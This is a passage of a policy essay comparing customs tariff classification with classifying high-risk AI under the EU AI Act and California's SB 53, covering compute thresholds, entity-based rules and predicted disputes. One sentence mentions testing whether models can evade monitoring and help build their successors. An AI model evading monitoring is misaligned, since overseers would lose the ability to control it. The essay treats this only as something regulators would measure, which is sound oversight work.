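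Developers could also game the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z." Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse and so look weaker than it was. They still think such a limit would help somewhat alongside other measures. Kaplan's own company wants to combine tests of what finished models can do with evidence on whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. That would measure the danger better than counting operations, but it would bring back much of the judgment that the count was supposed to replace.

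Training compute is harder to disguise, because it costs money and leaves records. But the records belong to the developer, so an authority checking the figure has to get them from the company or rely on outside estimates.

Legislators can adjust the number if they notice in time. The European Commission can do so by delegated act. In California, an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general revise which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for the first recommendations. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them.

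### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that legislators regulate the companies that develop frontier models instead of classifying the models. They suggest a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release. A rule that applies to a single model when it is sold can miss most of this behavior.

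This approach handles both problems described so far well. A company's obligations do not depend on which of its assistant's functions is the main one, and better algorithms do not by themselves bring its spending below the threshold. The approach is also more certain than a test of intended purpose, because accountants already measure revenue and spending.

SB 53 is partly a law of this kind. Its category of "large frontier developer" requires more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, up from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill. The law adds in the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot escape by splitting itself into subsidiaries. However, revenue is a poor measure for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing yet. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, tried to close such gaps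 with a whole list of measures, among them:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI as a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, or in revenue from AI products
- more than 500 employees working on AI

A longer list makes it harder to stay under every threshold, but it also creates more thresholds to argue about, such as what share of a search engine's revenue comes from AI. Besides its size test, the initiative required a company to control AI systems above a level of capability that a new state commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission would therefore still have had to decide how to measure a model.

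Rules based on size miss small companies that can build something dangerous, which takes less money each year as algorithms improve. These rules also do little for the job applicants and borrowers whom Annex III is meant to protect. A firm of 20 people can sell a biased hiring tool, and its customers may use it on thousands of applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan were concerned with the risks of frontier development, so this limits what their proposal could replace more than it counts against the proposal itself.

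In November 2026, California officials moved toward broader coverage by recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers could not escape these standards by being small or by training their models efficiently. But the legislature would have to define "AI company" and decide whether a bank becomes one when it fine-tunes another company's model to answer its customers.

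## What does the tariff record predict for disputes over AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Tariff cases are a good guide to some of the coming disputes over high-risk AI but misleading about others. Customs officers and AI authorities need to find out different things about a product, and they answer to different people when they make mistakes.

### Where the comparison fails

A customs officer has to give a smartwatch exactly one code, and so has to rank its functions or use a tie-breaker. An AI authority doesn't have to do either. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the "only relevant determinant" under Annex III is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. An assistant that its provider intends for 500 uses is high-risk if one of them is ranking job applicants. The long arguments about radios and pedometers therefore have no counterpart in Annex III,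 and the order of the areas in the list doesn't matter. Extra functions helped to keep Adidas's running watch out of the wristwatch heading, but an AI provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding unlisted uses to a listed one.

Customs officers can also examine the product they are classifying. "Samples are potent witnesses," a US customs court wrote in 1978, in a line the U.S. Court of International Trade later quoted in the X-Men case. An AI assistant offers no comparable sample, because what it does depends on the current version, the customer's instructions and the tools connected to it. A classification that is correct in March may be wrong by June, so early decisions about AI will probably settle fewer later cases than early decisions about tomatoes did.

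Governments use tariffs to raise revenue or protect industries, whereas legislators wrote Annex III to protect people. If customs picks the wrong heading, the importer can sue and recover the money. A rejected job applicant can't recover a job that has gone to someone else, and she may never learn that a misclassified assistant ranked her. She also has no say in how the provider classifies the assistant, so the authority may be the only one to challenge a classification that suits the provider. In customs, rival producers sometimes object, as American sugar producers did when they complained about Heartland's syrup. AI companies that have paid for a conformity assessment may start reporting competitors that have not.

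Judges in AI disputes may also be less tolerant of products designed to exploit the wording of a rule. The US Supreme Court let manufacturers darken their sugar because only Congress could change the color test. The Commission argues that the conditions in the Article 6(3) filter should be read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, among other things. If the Court of Justice agrees, a product that fits the words of a condition but defeats its purpose may still count as high-risk.

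Customs lawyers also have far more precedent to work with. Rabinovitch's *Bears, Backhoes, and Bottle Toppers* surveys forty years of tariff decisions by a single American trade judge. As of early December 2026, no authority or court appears to have decided a classification dispute under Article 6 of the AI Act, as would be expected before the Annex III duties begin. Enforcement of the Act has so far concerned other matters. In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

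The nearest substitute for precedent is the set of examples in the draft guidelines, which is searchable by area on an official website. The European Commission says its AI Office will keep collecting practical cases from providers, deployers and others. But the examples are mostly short hypotheticals, and the Commission chose how difficult to make them, whereas a customs ruling describes a real product that someone wanted to import.

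### Calo's toy robots

Few scholars seem to have compared tariff classification with the regulation of AI. The closest work is probably by Ryan Calo, an American law professor. In *A Short Tour Of Robot Case Law* (2009), he pointed out that the US tariff named robots as an example of non-human toys. He added that the two sides in the X-Men case had agreed, without a ruling, that a figure called Robot Wolverine was not human. He returned to tariffs in *Robots in American Law* (2016), a study of half a century of court cases involving robots.

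One of those cases was a 1958 dispute over a wind-up metal robot with hooks for hands and a clock painted on its front. The duty was 35 percent on metal toys that were "figures or images of animate objects" and 50 percent on other toys with a spring mechanism. The importers' lawyer called the toy "a synthetic man." Chief Judge Oliver, in *Marx v. United States*, consulted two dictionaries and decided that a robot is a machine, not a living thing. The toy therefore did not represent anything animate, and the importers owed 50 percent.

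In *Lewis Galoob Co. v. United States*, another judge, Maletz (1971), reached the same result for a battery-operated "astronaut" from Japan with a human face painted inside its head. He observed that no living being can swivel 360 degrees at the head and waist or fire guns from its chest. The duty was 35 percent instead of 21 percent.

The toy cases among those Calo studied are weak support for his conclusion that judges on the whole have poor and increasingly outdated views about robots, and so will struggle with new ones. In a 2016 summary for Slate, he wrote that the 1958 court distinguished a robot, which represents a human, from the toy, which represented only a robot. But the idea that robots represent humans came from the importers' lawyer, and Oliver did not adopt it. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) stresses that one dictionary emphasized robots'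 similarities to people and the other their differences. But both described a machine, so Oliver would have reached the same answer from either. The tariff used the word "animate," and knowing more about robotics would hardly have led a judge to consider a wind-up toy alive.

A tax case that Calo also discusses supports him better. In 1987, a Maryland court had to decide whether the singing mechanical puppets at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants gave a "performance," which would have triggered a tax on the food. The court argued that a robot could not be spontaneous enough to perform. That reasoning is weaker now, since a modern chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Calo's concern also applies more strongly to Article 6 than to toys, because a judge can look at a toy's face but needs technical evidence to tell whether an assistant's ranking influenced a decision.

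### Where disputes will cluster

The six predictions that follow are inferences from the tariff record and the wording of the Act. Calo made no predictions about Article 6, which did not exist in 2016, and nobody else seems to have derived any from customs law. The prediction about non-binding guidance has the most evidence so far, and the one about differences between countries has the least.

Importers go to court when a product's category is uncertain and the higher duty would be expensive. For the toy robots, the difference in duty was 15 percentage points in 1958 and 14 in 1971. For the X-Men it was only 5.2 points, but the dispute still led to four opinions from the trade court while four related lawsuits waited for the outcome. By 2002, however, all toys could enter the United States duty-free, and Judge Barzilay remarked in a footnote that her case, the first on its question under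 the new tariff, might also be the last.

This pattern should carry over to AI, because a system that becomes high-risk goes from few obligations to the strictest ones. Software sold only for ranking résumés faces those obligations, but there is little doubt about its category. The cases that are both uncertain and expensive will mostly involve general-purpose assistants and agents that come close to a listed use with many customers, such as hiring or lending. Industry's strongest objections to the Commission's draft guidelines were about such systems. The draft also has about nine pages on recruitment and only about two on evaluating what students have learned, but this is weak evidence because page counts may reflect who asked the most questions.

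This prediction would be wrong if most disputes in the first two or three years concerned products with a single function, or if companies mainly argued that their software is not AI. The second could happen, because the employees Schnitzer and colleagues observed had trouble with the definition of an AI system.

### Documents and designs that avoid the category

Sugar makers darkened their product and Ford installed disposable seats to get a lower duty. Importers have also described what their goods represent in whatever way would lower the duty. In 1958 their lawyers argued that a toy robot resembled a man, and by the 1990s they were arguing that figures with human faces were not human.

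AI providers should find it even easier than importers to influence how their products are classified, because intended purpose depends heavily on what they write. An importer pays duty on every shipment, but an AI provider probably bears much of the cost of a conformity assessment only once per system. A small provider with few customers to spread that cost across may therefore be the most tempted to avoid it by describing its product narrowly.

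Providers can change a product's design as well as its documents. Emotion recognition is on the high-risk list as a biometric use. In the Commission's view, software that infers emotions from how a person types uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the words, to describe the tone of an article, does not. A company that detects angry customers by their typing rhythm could switch to analyzing their word choice and perhaps leave the category, though it would still be judging the same customers for the same purpose. A camera system that follows a red scarf instead of a face also avoids using biometric data.

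The evidence so far is, if anything, against this prediction. In 2024 and 2025, large providers' usage policies allowed customers to use their products for hiring and lending, though the companies still have a year to change those policies. Researchers could save copies of the policies and sales pages now and compare them with the versions in force after December 2, 2027. If the large providers keep promoting hiring uses and accept the high-risk obligations, perhaps because employers will pay more for a compliant product, the customs analogy will have failed on this point.

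Regulators may also be able to measure paper exclusions by adapting Fisman and Wei's comparison of Chinese and Hong Kong trade records. Certain deployers of high-risk systems, including banks that assess borrowers, will have to send the results of their fundamental rights assessments to an authority, which could compare them with the providers' documents. Suppose 40 banks report using an assistant to judge borrowers, while its provider excludes lending in all its materials. The exclusion would then do little except protect the provider. The comparison would understate the problem because it would miss any bank that ignored both the exclusion and its duty to report.

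### Different answers in different countries

The HS is uniform on paper, but customs authorities have put similar smartwatches under different headings, and even HMRC's own classifications have differed. The Commission writes in the draft that classification under Annex III will have a "uniform effect" throughout the EU, subject to national powers in fields such as education. This describes what the law requires, and authorities may still apply it differently.

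National authorities will probably differ at first in how they apply phrases such as "preparatory task" to real products. Unlike an importer, an AI provider will have no binding ruling to rely on if a second authority disagrees with the first.

Still, the authorities will probably disagree less than the world's customs services do, because they will share one set of guidelines and, ultimately, one court. The AI Office will supervise most of the best-known assistants, so each of those should get a single answer. Conflicts are more likely over narrower tools and over assistants that companies build on someone else's model.

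No national decisions exist yet to compare. A direct test would give authorities in several countries the same ten hard-to-classify product descriptions and ask them to classify each one, with reasons. If they agreed on nine, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. An absence of reported conflicts would be much weaker evidence, because it might only mean that few authorities had looked.

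### The return of the main function

Annex III has no main-function test, but officials will probably still weigh functions when they decide what the system is and whether the filter exempts it. In *Cragstan Corp. v. United States*, the court considered a baby doll permanently attached to a wheeled walking mechanism. It decided that the toy was more than a figure of a living being, because without the walker it would be "merely another baby doll." An AI authority will face a similar problem when a provider says that its résumé reader is separate from the agents that choose whom to interview. The Commission's rule on linked components depends on whether their joint outputs "materially influence" a decision, which is a matter of degree.

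The filter also involves weighing, because the Commission decides whether a task is preparatory by considering its role in the decision-making process and how close it comes to the final human decision. Many outputs, such as a summary that puts an applicant's weaknesses first, fall between background information and a recommendation.

Even the list sometimes requires such comparisons, and the reasoning is familiar from customs law. When a lender assesses the personal creditworthiness of an owner who backs a company's loan, the Commission does not count this as the listed use, because the company is the "primary beneficiary".

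Profiling is an exception, because any amount of it rules out the filter. In one of the Commission's examples, customs software that rates the risk of a shipment from its container number, route and payment method is not profiling, because it evaluates goods. If the provider added a score for the truck driver's reliability, the software would be profiling the driver, and the filter would be ruled out even if the score were a minor feature.

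Authorities might decide most cases from features they can identify without weighing the importance of different functions, such as whether the software produces a score for a person. If their published decisions rely on such features and seldom discuss how important a function was, the main-function test will not have returned in AI law.

### Guidance that works like law

Customs officers followed the EU's non-binding explanatory notes, and authorities are likely to treat the guidelines on Article 6 in the same way.

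Advisers are already urging companies to take the draft guidelines seriously. The law firm Gowling WLG calls using the draft as a roadmap "the only sensible approach for most businesses." Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, warns that a company whose classification contradicts them will need a reasoned file as well as a defensible legal argument. Advisers profit when guidance seems important, so their statements are not neutral evidence of what authorities will do. But if clients act on the advice, the draft will shape products before any authority has applied it.

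American customs law shows how this can fail. The trade court decides for itself what a tariff heading means, and it follows an ordinary customs ruling only as far as it finds the ruling persuasive. In the X-Men case, it rejected a classification that customs headquarters had adopted in five rulings. The Commission's paragraph on general-purpose systems has a doubtful basis in the Act, so a provider willing to litigate could likewise persuade a court to reject it, though most companies will not want to be the one that tries.

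If the Commission lost early in the Court of Justice, its interpretation would not last as long, but many providers would already have rewritten their documents to fit it. A series of cases in which providers openly departed from the guidelines, explained why, and persuaded the authorities would be stronger evidence against the prediction.

### Late additions to the list

Smartphones, drones and 3D printers took between 9 and 34 years to get their own entries in the HS. Adding a new use to Annex III should be faster if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas, because the Commission can add it itself. Delay is more likely for a danger outside those areas, and it would do more harm than in customs, where a product without its own entry still has a code and a duty rate.

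The Commission was late with its guidelines on the Act, and the European standards bodies were late with their standards. But in July 2026 legislators added a ban on systems that make intimate images without consent, and it took effect on December 2 of that year. Legislators can evidently act fast when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone will defend the product.

AI companions may be a better test, because many people like them and the evidence of harm is harder to interpret. In November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes representatives of business and civil society, discussed companions and agents as possible subjects for their work, according to Uuk. If the EU adds a use from outside the eight areas within about three years of the first solid evidence of serious harm, the tariff record will have been a poor predictor. Researchers would need to agree in advance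 on what counts as that first evidence, because the length of the smartphone's delay depends on which phone it is measured from.
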